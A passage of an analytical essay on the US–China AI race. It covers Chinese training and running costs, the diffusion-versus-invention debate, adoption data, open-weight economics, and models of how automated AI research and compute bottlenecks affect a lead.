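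At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis published a very different number, estimating that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy. That figure covers the whole fleet, which SemiAnalysis put at around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek shared the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two used it for experiments, training other models, answering users and High-Flyer's trading. This is an outside firm's estimate, so it is less certain than DeepSeek's count of its own computing hours.

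The two figures can both be right, because one is the cost of renting chips for a single training run and the other is the purchase price of all the equipment, most of which was being used for other work. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, roughly 4 percent of the fleet that SemiAnalysis described, for about two months.

Many people nevertheless compared the $6 million with the entire budgets of American labs. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi likens this to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. He thinks DeepSeek did spend less on a like-for-like basis, but by a far smaller margin.

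Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough guess at the missing part. If V3's run took the same share of research compute spending as the final runs they studied (9.6 to 22.6 percent), the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, because DeepSeek was also working on other models. Even so, this estimate is about 1 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, though OpenAI's figure covers a year of work on many models.

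The same caution applies to newer claims. Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released in late 2025, cost $4.6 million to train, according to a CNBC report cited in *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. As with V3, that figure is believable for the training run but much less so as the cost of all the work that led up to it.

The right figure for a model of the race depends on what the follower is doing. If a company already knows what works, it needs little more than the cost of the training run. If it wants to find out for itself, it also needs a large stock of chips, which DeepSeek had.

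### What Kimi K3 showed

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for the earlier K2 series. Moonshot limited the computation such a large model needs by dividing most of it into 896 sub-networks, called experts, and using only 16 of them for each piece of text. It also introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the memory and computation needed for long documents. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts all but one of the replaced components as efficiency measures. The exception lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers.

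Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that these changes and better training methods improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times compared with K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this measure as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. Moonshot is therefore claiming a roughly 2.5-fold increase in its multiplier in the formula above.

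This is weak evidence of how Moonshot compares with American labs, because the baseline is Moonshot's own earlier model and American labs have been improving too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. K2 came out in July 2025, so a gain of 2.5 times by July 2026 is close to the usual pace. The announcement also gives no training cost. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2, and if Moonshot used, say, four times as much compute to train it, then effective compute rose tenfold and more of the increase came from chips than from efficiency.

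People in the industry disagreed about what the release meant. Commentators such as Alberto were the most enthusiastic. *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* argues that DeepSeek had shown how efficient a Chinese lab could be under hardware restrictions, and that Moonshot had now used similar efficiency gains to match the best American models. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the lag had shrunk to weeks.

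Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, accepted part of Somaia's argument. He said a small, very talented team with strong research on training methods, architecture and data had made up for much of the missing compute. But he added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. Some of their apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute that nobody counted. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres offers a partial test. If Moonshot slows down once large rentals require a licence, that would suggest its progress depended heavily on rented chips.

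Somaia's example of engineering under scarcity also supports her case less than it seems to. She said that Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. The Decoder describes Mooncake as a system for training, but Moonshot calls it an inference architecture, which means that it makes finished models cheaper to run. This isn't evidence that a lab can train a frontier model with less compute.

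To thezvi, K3 was nothing out of the ordinary. On a preliminary and unofficial estimate, K3's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and he put it about six months behind the best American ones. He attributes many of its gains to size. Larger models tend to be better, slower and more expensive, and he expected that it would be a while before Moonshot could make another such jump. (He thinks distillation from Claude explains some of the rest.)

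His reading counts against a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't refute the view that efficiency offsets a shortage of chips. Chinese developers have kept to their trend with a fraction of the American compute. Efficient engineering could explain this, but so could borrowed methods or rented chips, and K3's place on the trend line isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Moonshot AI used more compute to improve its next model. In October 2026, the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced a model built on K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when developers train it further to carry out tasks. In Artificial Analysis's tests of work in a computer terminal, the new model solved 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 13 percent for K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts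 with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot says it also reworked its training software so that each addition of compute would bring steady returns. The company still needed the extra chips, and better engineering made them worth using, which is how Anthropic describes the relationship between the two.

### Cheap to train and cheap to run

A model can be cheap to train and expensive to run, or the reverse. Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. K3's launch price was $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, and R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30. But token prices can mislead, because one model may generate far more tokens than another to finish the same task. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore measured the average cost per task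 in its evaluations.

| Model | Developer | Average cost per task, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $1.04 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | $1.80 |

K3 cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8, a model of similar ability, but only 10 percent less than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Since its tokens were 40 to 50 percent cheaper than Sol's, K3 must have used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, had also noticed K3's high token use when he tried it, and doubted that it was cheap to run. Moonshot claimed a much larger saving of 60 to 80 percent against rival frontier models on several coding tests, The Indian Express reported. Coding suits Moonshot's system because it can often reuse the processing of text it has already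 read, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused text.

A model's price is also an imperfect guide to what the company spends running it. K3's output tokens cost nearly four times as much as those of Moonshot's previous model, and Goldman Sachs saw K3 as showing a greater ability to charge for frontier performance. Three months later, Moonshot cut the price by a third for K3.1 Pro, which is built on the same model. Customers can't tell whether Moonshot had found cheaper ways to run the model or had accepted a smaller margin.

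The evidence that Chinese models are cheap is stronger for models some way below the frontier. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. This was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public tests or charged significantly more per token. On tasks that both models had solved, DeepSeek's was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

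That advantage is useful but modest, and it is over a small model that OpenAI sells cheaply. It is still an improvement for DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the company's earlier models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. A later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash 0731, did better still. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from Artificial Analysis on which it cost about $0.028 per task, while several models of similar or lower ability, most of them also Chinese, cost ten times as much.

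For a country short of chips, the hardware needed to run a model matters more than the price. K3's parameters alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the newsletter writer genaiassembling says Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after the launch because it didn't have enough compute. K3 also took about 2.5 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's set of long office tasks. This fits Somaia's claim that a small lab may be able to make a frontier model that it can't afford to serve.

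Open weights let Moonshot pass some of that burden to companies with their own chips, but they don't help with Moonshot's own research, which already includes running K3. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on making code run faster on its chips.

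## The view that use across the economy decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who uses it. General-purpose technologies, such as computers, have uses in almost every industry. Ding argues that they raise a country's productivity only once firms in many industries have learned to work with them, which takes years and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

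Ding's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them. The two usually go together, because the country that pioneers a technique has a head start in using it. But a country can absorb what others invent. Ding cites an estimate that over 90 percent of productivity improvements in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

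His cautionary example is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Many Western observers expected it to keep rising. Yet one comparison of nine fields of technology ranked it first among the countries studied for pioneering innovations and last for spreading them through the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that the technology in everyday use did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major industry. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth had slowed.

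The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary of Ding's book of that name, lists three more cases: Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America and Germany overtaking it in the second, and Japan's challenge to America in the third. The Japanese case is closest to today's argument. A reviewer recounts in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* that Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s. But the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists, spread computers more widely through its workforce, and kept its economic lead.

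These cases are good evidence that invention isn't enough, but weaker evidence that diffusion was decisive, because the countries differed in many other ways. Soviet managers, for example, worked under central planning and had little competition to push them to adopt new technology.

Ding thinks China now has a diffusion deficit of its own. It ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones met his minimum standard for training average AI engineers, which was having at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. He treats China's successes in high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions. Ding, who did most to develop this view, therefore expects diffusion to favour the United States and thinks Washington worries too much about China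 overtaking it. Several later writers agree with him about what matters but rate China's chances much higher.

### A contest with no finishing line

If use across the economy decides the race, the result is a quantity that builds up over years, such as economic output, military strength or market share, rather than the date on which a country reaches superintelligence.

A country whose models score lower on every test can still gain more from AI each year if its firms use AI for more of their tasks. Suppose an American model is 20 percent more useful than a Chinese one on each task, but Chinese firms use AI for 30 percent of their tasks and American firms for 20 percent. If the Chinese model's usefulness is 1, China gains 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and the United States gains 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24. American models would have to be 50 percent more useful per task to make up for the difference in adoption.

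The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this kind of contest a platform race, an endless game in which the outcome depends on whose technology is adopted by developers and companies. It contrasts this with a simple race to a benchmark, where the lead changes often and brings no lasting advantage.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects the two countries to lead in different areas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he predicts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would sell the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker and cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. His argument depends on weaker models being good enough, and he thinks they already are for drafting text, translation, routine code and customer service. He also thinks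 that Washington's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip makes this split more likely.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Kahl said China was most likely to beat the United States badly in physical applications of AI, which he described as "turning bits into atoms".

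Chan gave Congress a similar account in April 2026. He accepted that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the race depended only on compute and AGI. But he sees China competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, and he thinks the winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. Chinese manufacturers already make the batteries, sensors and electronics that robots need, so he expects them to mass-produce robots more easily than American firms. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee describes Chinese companies using "good enough" AI to guide robotic arms, screen hospital patients and catch defects on production lines.

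Dan Wang used to expect China to win in the long run for much the same reasons. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, he credits China with more electricity, more researchers and better coordinated efforts to bring AI into the whole economy. He also cites a survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

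Wang has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. He puts the American advantage at about seven to one and thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from competing with the best American ones. He also says Chinese founders have to fear their government and face weak demand at home, while American businesses are still energetically looking for new uses for AI.

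His reasons matter for adoption as well as for building the best model. The more work offices and factories give to AI, the more chips the country needs, and firms with weak sales have less money to spend on new technology. Chip counts therefore matter under the adoption view too, although it is often presented as an alternative to counting chips.

### A simulation of the two economies

Two researchers in Beijing tried to put numbers on this view in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. They start with a standard formula for a country's output:

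output = efficiency × workers^α × capital^(1−α)

The exponent α sets how much output depends on workers rather than capital, and is a little under 0.6 for both countries. The researchers then add AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) in two main ways. In one version, the agents make human workers more productive. In the other, they are a second workforce that produces its own output with its own share of the country's capital. Further versions add a bonus for having many agents in use, but the bonus is always less than 1 percent of output. The simulation covers 20 years.

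The United States keeps its lead when AI only helps workers, because the gains level off. When AI produces independently, output keeps growing with the number of agents, and China begins to catch up. The researchers conclude that China could narrow the gap in the medium to long term and might overtake the United States.

The table shows what the formulas give with the published settings, leaving out the small bonus.

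| What AI does | Share of capital given to AI | Chinese output as a share of American, at the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps workers | 15% in both countries | 57% | 57% |
| Produces on its own | 15% in both countries | 87% | 97% |
| Produces on its own | 5% in China, 15% in the US | 73% | 78% |

The 15 percent share comes from a report that 15 percent of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI, a figure that doesn't measure capital. Elsewhere the researchers estimate the shares at 5 percent for China and 15 percent for the United States. The last row uses those estimates, and in it China barely catches up at all.

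The jump from 57 to 87 percent is stranger, because it happens at the start, before the number of agents has grown. It comes from how the researchers estimated AI's productivity. They took each country's output in 2019, subtracted what its workers would have produced at 2010 levels of efficiency, and credited the rest to AI agents. By that method, AI produced about 40 percent of China's output and 30 percent of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The method actually credits AI with a decade of growth from every other source, and China grew faster over that decade.

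Other choices help China too. The researchers let Chinese AI improve towards the American level while American AI stands still. If the two become equally efficient, and both countries give AI 15 percent of their capital, China ends about a fifth ahead. The researchers justify faster growth in the number of Chinese agents by pointing to installations of industrial robots, though software agents have little in common with those machines. The formulas also don't limit the number of agents to what a country's chips can run. China does best in the version where AI does the work by itself, although a shortage of chips would hurt most in that kind of economy.

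The simulation usefully distinguishes AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them, because adoption has very different effects in the two cases. Someone who expects China to gain from wide adoption should state which they mean. But the simulation's forecast is not evidence that China will catch up.

### Measuring adoption

The simulation's sources also show how poor the data are. They include these figures for companies.

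| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that regularly use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations that have automated whole processes with it | 19% | 24% |
| Enterprises that have adopted generative AI | 15% (reported for 2023) | 68% (2024) |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both countries' figures come from one source, although the researchers took them from a trade website. In the first row, which measures breadth of use, China leads by about 1.3 to 1, so American models would need to be roughly 30 percent more useful per task to cancel out that lead. In the second row, which measures depth, the United States leads by about the same margin. The second row is the better guide if most of the economic gain comes from redesigning whole processes.

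The figures in the third row can't be compared, because they come from different years and sources. The Chinese figure of 15 percent is also so far below 83 percent that the two must count different firms or different kinds of use. A company where one team uses a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI can both count as adopters. Counting the workers who use AI doesn't give a reliable comparison either. The researchers cite a finding that 28 percent of American employees had used generative AI at work, but they have no matching survey for China. Instead, they multiply China's 230 million users of generative AI by the share of respondents in another survey whose organisations used it.

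Industrial robots are easier to count. China accounts for about 52 percent of the world's annual installations. Curves fitted to data for 2014 to 2023 put installations in 2023 at roughly 295,000 in China and 37,000 in the United States, a ratio of eight to one. China has nearly five times as many workers, though, so the ratio per worker is only about 1.6 to 1. Installations were still accelerating in China but had levelled off in the United States. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so these figures show how readily Chinese factories automate rather than how much AI they use.

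Humanoid robots depend more on AI, but the market is still small. Chan reports that the Chinese maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 in 2025, and that Chinese carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO were experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines. China's strength in manufacturing hasn't given it the lead in every physical use of AI. Chan notes that many people regard two American systems, Google's Waymo and Tesla's FSD, as the world leaders in self-driving cars.

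Ding's evidence is also old. His count of universities predates ChatGPT, and his ranking measures general use of information technology. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor makes the same inference from China's slow adoption of earlier technologies, and adds regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled AI practitioners. These are reasonable grounds for expecting China to struggle, but neither the old indicators nor the surveys in the table can show whether it has struggled since 2025.

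### Popular abroad, but not always profitable

Open weights suit firms that have little money or hold sensitive data, because these firms can use the model without paying the developer for each use or sending data to its servers. They also suit firms that need to change the model for an unusual job, or to keep using a working version even if the developer withdraws it.

Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers now build more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Teams in Japan and Africa and start-ups in Silicon Valley build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

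But downloads are a poor measure of market share. A customer who pays to use a closed American model downloads nothing, so most use of the leading American models isn't counted. One download might serve millions of people, while another might be deleted after a student tries the model once. The figures show that Chinese developers lead in open models, but not that more of the world's work runs on Chinese models than on American ones.

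It is also unclear how much China gains when foreigners use its models. Airbnb is an American company, and if Qwen makes its customer service cheaper, most of the benefit goes to Airbnb and its customers. By Ding's reasoning, the United States would be successfully absorbing a foreign innovation. China's gain is influence over the tools and standards that developers use, and Kahl worries that the Communist Party's values will spread with the models.

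The developer of an open model doesn't earn much money from it directly. Anyone with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it, so the developer competes with companies that spent nothing on training. Chan says closed models have made American companies far more successful at earning revenue directly from their models. A free model can still pay for itself if it brings in other business. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are all expanding their cloud services abroad, and a company that chooses Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Moonshot has no cloud business that could benefit in this way.

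Cheap models can therefore help the Chinese economy while hurting the companies that make them. A factory benefits from a free model even if the developer earns nothing, but the developer still has to pay for the next model. Wang points out that American labs use their higher revenue to attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese ones. If Chinese developers can't earn enough to keep up, Chinese firms will eventually be adopting models that lag further behind American ones.

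### If AI automates its own research

This argument assumes that the best American and Chinese models remain fairly close in capability. Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution took DeepSeek's success as proof that the race is to adopt AI, not to invent it, because DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's best model with fewer resources. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to widen the gap. In the earlier example, American models had to be 50 percent more useful per task than Chinese models to offset China's wider adoption. If automated research made them three times as useful, the United States would gain 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 a year, compared with China's 0.30, despite slower adoption.

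Defenders of the adoption view can answer that a much more capable model isn't necessarily much more useful. Suppose half the time it takes to bring a new battery to market goes on design, which AI can speed up, and the other half on building factories and testing. AI that designs ten times as fast cuts the total time by 45 percent, while AI that designs a hundred times as fast cuts it by only 49.5 percent. A country that can build and test quickly therefore gains more than a country with better design AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the most important long-term benefits to go to countries that learn to close the gap between invention and widespread use.

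The best reply is that very capable AI would speed up adoption too. Ding's main bottleneck is a shortage of engineers who can fit AI into ordinary businesses, and AI that can do an engineer's job removes much of that shortage. It could rewrite a company's old software, train the staff and design the robots for the other half of the battery project. Earlier general-purpose technologies couldn't do this kind of work, so the history of electricity or computers is a limited guide to AI. Still, building factories and getting regulatory approval take time, and managers may refuse to hand over control. I expect adoption to speed up most in software and office work, where America is strong, and least in manufacturing.

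Military and cyber capabilities are harder for the adoption view to explain.

Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his argument was about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A tool for breaking into computer networks doesn't have to spread through an economy to be useful. One government team with enough chips could use it within weeks of the model being ready. This is the strongest reason to rank having the best model first, as Anthropic does, because a country behind in adoption could still do a rival serious harm.

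That speed applies mainly to software. An army that wants better drones has to manufacture them, train people to use them and change how its units fight, which is why Kahl and Mitre treat military adoption as a separate race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

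In an academic study, three researchers in Brazil scored the US and China yes or no on five factors and concluded that government investment and military integration mattered most, according to Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race*. But they compared only the two leading countries, so their method could find what the two have in common but not what put them ahead of other countries.

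The effect of cyber weapons depends heavily on how long the follower goes without a comparable model. If the lag is two months, the leader has little time to attack before the follower can use similar AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. Over a two-year lag, the leader could repeatedly break into the follower's power grid, weapons laboratories and AI companies. Wide adoption of AI would then make the follower more vulnerable, because more of its economy would run on software that the leader could attack.

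## Whether automated research widens a lead

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic expect the country with more chips to widen its lead once AI does most AI research. This requires AI to speed up research a great deal, and the leader to gain more from the speed-up than a follower that reaches the same level of AI some months later. The published evidence is mostly about how much AI speeds up research, and nearly all of it comes from American companies. Nobody has measured the effect on the follower, so analysts have to estimate it with models.

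### The research equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and most models of automated AI research adapt it:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software quality, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines research labour (human or automated) with the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but below 1 it adds less because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

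Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. As software improves, A^β gets larger, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement. A developer has to keep adding effort to keep improving its software at the same rate.

Automation could make research effort grow as software improves. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat R as labour alone and suppose that AI does all of it. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

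Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With those averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

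That result is fragile. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval for r includes values well below 1, where progress fades. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, when one would expect them to get in each other's way. Chips may explain part of this, since developers' compute grew very fast over the same years and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. They also discuss the need for experiment compute but leave it out of the equation, which matters a lot in a race between a country with many chips and one with few.

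### The compute bottleneck

Automation could increase the number of researchers far faster than anyone can build the chips they need for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, at a company with at most thousands of human researchers. If the number of chips for experiments stays the same, each automated researcher will have very little computing power for testing ideas.

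The AI Futures Project estimated that, because of this bottleneck, 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would speed up research only 25-fold. It argued that two to four times as much talent "barely even registers" on that scale.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Take the simplest way of combining the two inputs, in which

pace = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

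The model has constant returns, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. If 1,000 times the labour with the same compute gives 25 times the pace, then 1,000^a = 25 and a = ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Doubling labour alone then gives 2^0.47 = 1.4 times the pace, and quadrupling it gives 1.9 times.

Research that ran 1.9 times as fast would be a noticeable gain for a country, and a larger one than the American advantage in compute provides. The project puts the leading American developer's compute at 1.5 to 2 times as much. Because the exponent on compute is 0.53, that makes American research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast at a given level of AI. Twice the talent would almost cancel twice the compute, and four times the talent would more than cancel it. If China did have that much more talent, the project's estimate implies that talent would matter about as much as chips while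 people are still doing the research.

The 25-times figure is also a poor guide to the effect of small changes, because curves of very different shapes can pass through it. Their shape depends on how easily researchers and chips can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Near σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. The formula above has σ = 1. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for many of the missing chips. The first three rows below all give 25 times the pace for 1,000 times the labour.

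| How labour and compute combine | Pace with 2× the talent | Pace with 4× the talent | Pace with 1,000× the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.47 (σ = 1) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 25 |
| Fixed exponent of 0.14, taken from spending | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In the second row, no number of researchers can push the pace above about 26. A modest talent advantage still matters more here than in the other rows, because the pace can get near 25 only if labour is the scarce input at the start, and the first extra researchers then help a great deal. The third row supports the project's dismissal of talent, but it assumes that researchers can substitute for chips fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that chips decide the race.

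The last row uses the project's other piece of evidence, that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to read such a figure. A company that divides its budget well will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly that input affects its output. One part staff to six parts compute gives labour an exponent of 1/7, or 0.14. Talent then barely matters, but neither does automation, since even 1,000 times the researchers would not quite triple the pace. (OpenAI's compute bill probably includes chips that serve customers, so the real exponent is likely to be higher.)

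Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies' research spending and got two opposite results. In their main model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so automated research could accelerate without many more chips. When they allowed for frontier-scale experiments becoming more demanding, σ was about 0, meaning extra researchers were of little use without extra chips. Their data on compute and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

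A lot depends on whether experiments that use little compute can show what will work at full scale. Sometimes they can't. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains over older designs when developers train it with a lot of compute, but fairly small gains when they use little. A team with few chips might have tested it and dropped it. Better software doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also makes the frontier model that the experiment has to resemble effectively bigger.

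A bottleneck tight enough to make talent unimportant could also prevent runaway progress. If chips stay fixed and automated labour grows in step with software, progress speeds itself up only when the exponent on labour is larger than β. The AI Futures Project's figure implies an exponent of 0.47, and the average estimate of β is about 1. With these values, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by about 30 percent, so there would be one large burst of progress followed by a slowdown. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different models.

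AI systems that do research could ease this bottleneck by becoming more capable, not only more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the two effects separate parameters. Efficiency gains provide more AI research from each chip, while capability gains shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters because the tasks depend on one another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, even an unlimited number of AI systems can speed up the whole by at most ten times. Cutting the human share to a hundredth raises the limit to 100 times. The model doesn't cover shortages of chips for training or experiments, so it doesn't show whether more capable systems would get around those as well.

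### Two countries at different speeds

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries have been moving at the same pace. For the next year, automation lets the leader move at three times that pace and the follower at 1.5 times. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, counted from the follower's starting position.

| Months since automation | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap | Lag |
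|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 4 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 months |
| 8 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 6 months |
| 12 | 42 | 18 | 24 | 8 months |

At the end of the year, the follower is at level 18. The leader passed that level in the fourth month, so the lag is eight months, only two more than at the start. But the gap in capability has quadrupled, from 6 to 24 months of progress at the old pace.

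The lag shrinks at first, even as the follower falls further behind in capability, because for four months the follower is repeating progress that the leader made at the old, slower pace. Once the follower reaches the progress that the leader made with automated help, the lag grows by half a month every month. A shrinking lag in the first months of automated research would therefore be poor evidence that the follower is keeping up.

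Automated research widens the leader's software advantage even if the follower speeds up exactly as the leader did, only six months later. With the numbers from Chan and colleagues, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as the follower's at the start and about 50 times as good after 17 months. Such a lead could matter in a cyberattack, but the follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader.

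For the lag to grow, the follower has to move more slowly than the leader did at the same level of capability. Automation makes a shortage of chips slow the follower more. While people do the research, a follower with half the chips still has all its staff, and with an exponent of 0.53 on compute, the leader is 1.4 times as fast. Once AI does the research, half the chips also means half the researchers, and with constant returns the leader is twice as fast. If the leader has five times as many chips, automation raises its speed advantage from 2.4 times to five times, so the follower needs five years to make the progress the leader made in one.

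That is a good argument for the first view. It assumes that AI can do most of the research, that the leader keeps its advantage in chips, and that the follower can't copy the leader's answers, but it doesn't require progress to speed itself up.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that many better algorithms may pay off only in large training runs, which would help the side with more chips. In an extreme version of their model, even perfect algorithms raise capability only to the square of the training compute, so a fivefold advantage in compute becomes a 25-fold advantage in capability. They also offer another explanation, which is better for the follower. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have plenty of chips, and a country with fewer chips would have more reason to look for methods that work on a smaller scale.

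Second, companies with better models earn more revenue, which they can use to buy more chips and improve their models further. American companies can already do this, but export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best chips.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without more chips or people. They multiplied three quantities: how much software progress extra research effort brings, how much research effort better AI adds, and how much better AI becomes when software improves. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

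They set the first quantity at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rise with compute. They had almost no evidence on the second, so they calculated the value needed to pass the threshold, which is an increase in research effort of about 15 percent for each extra point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

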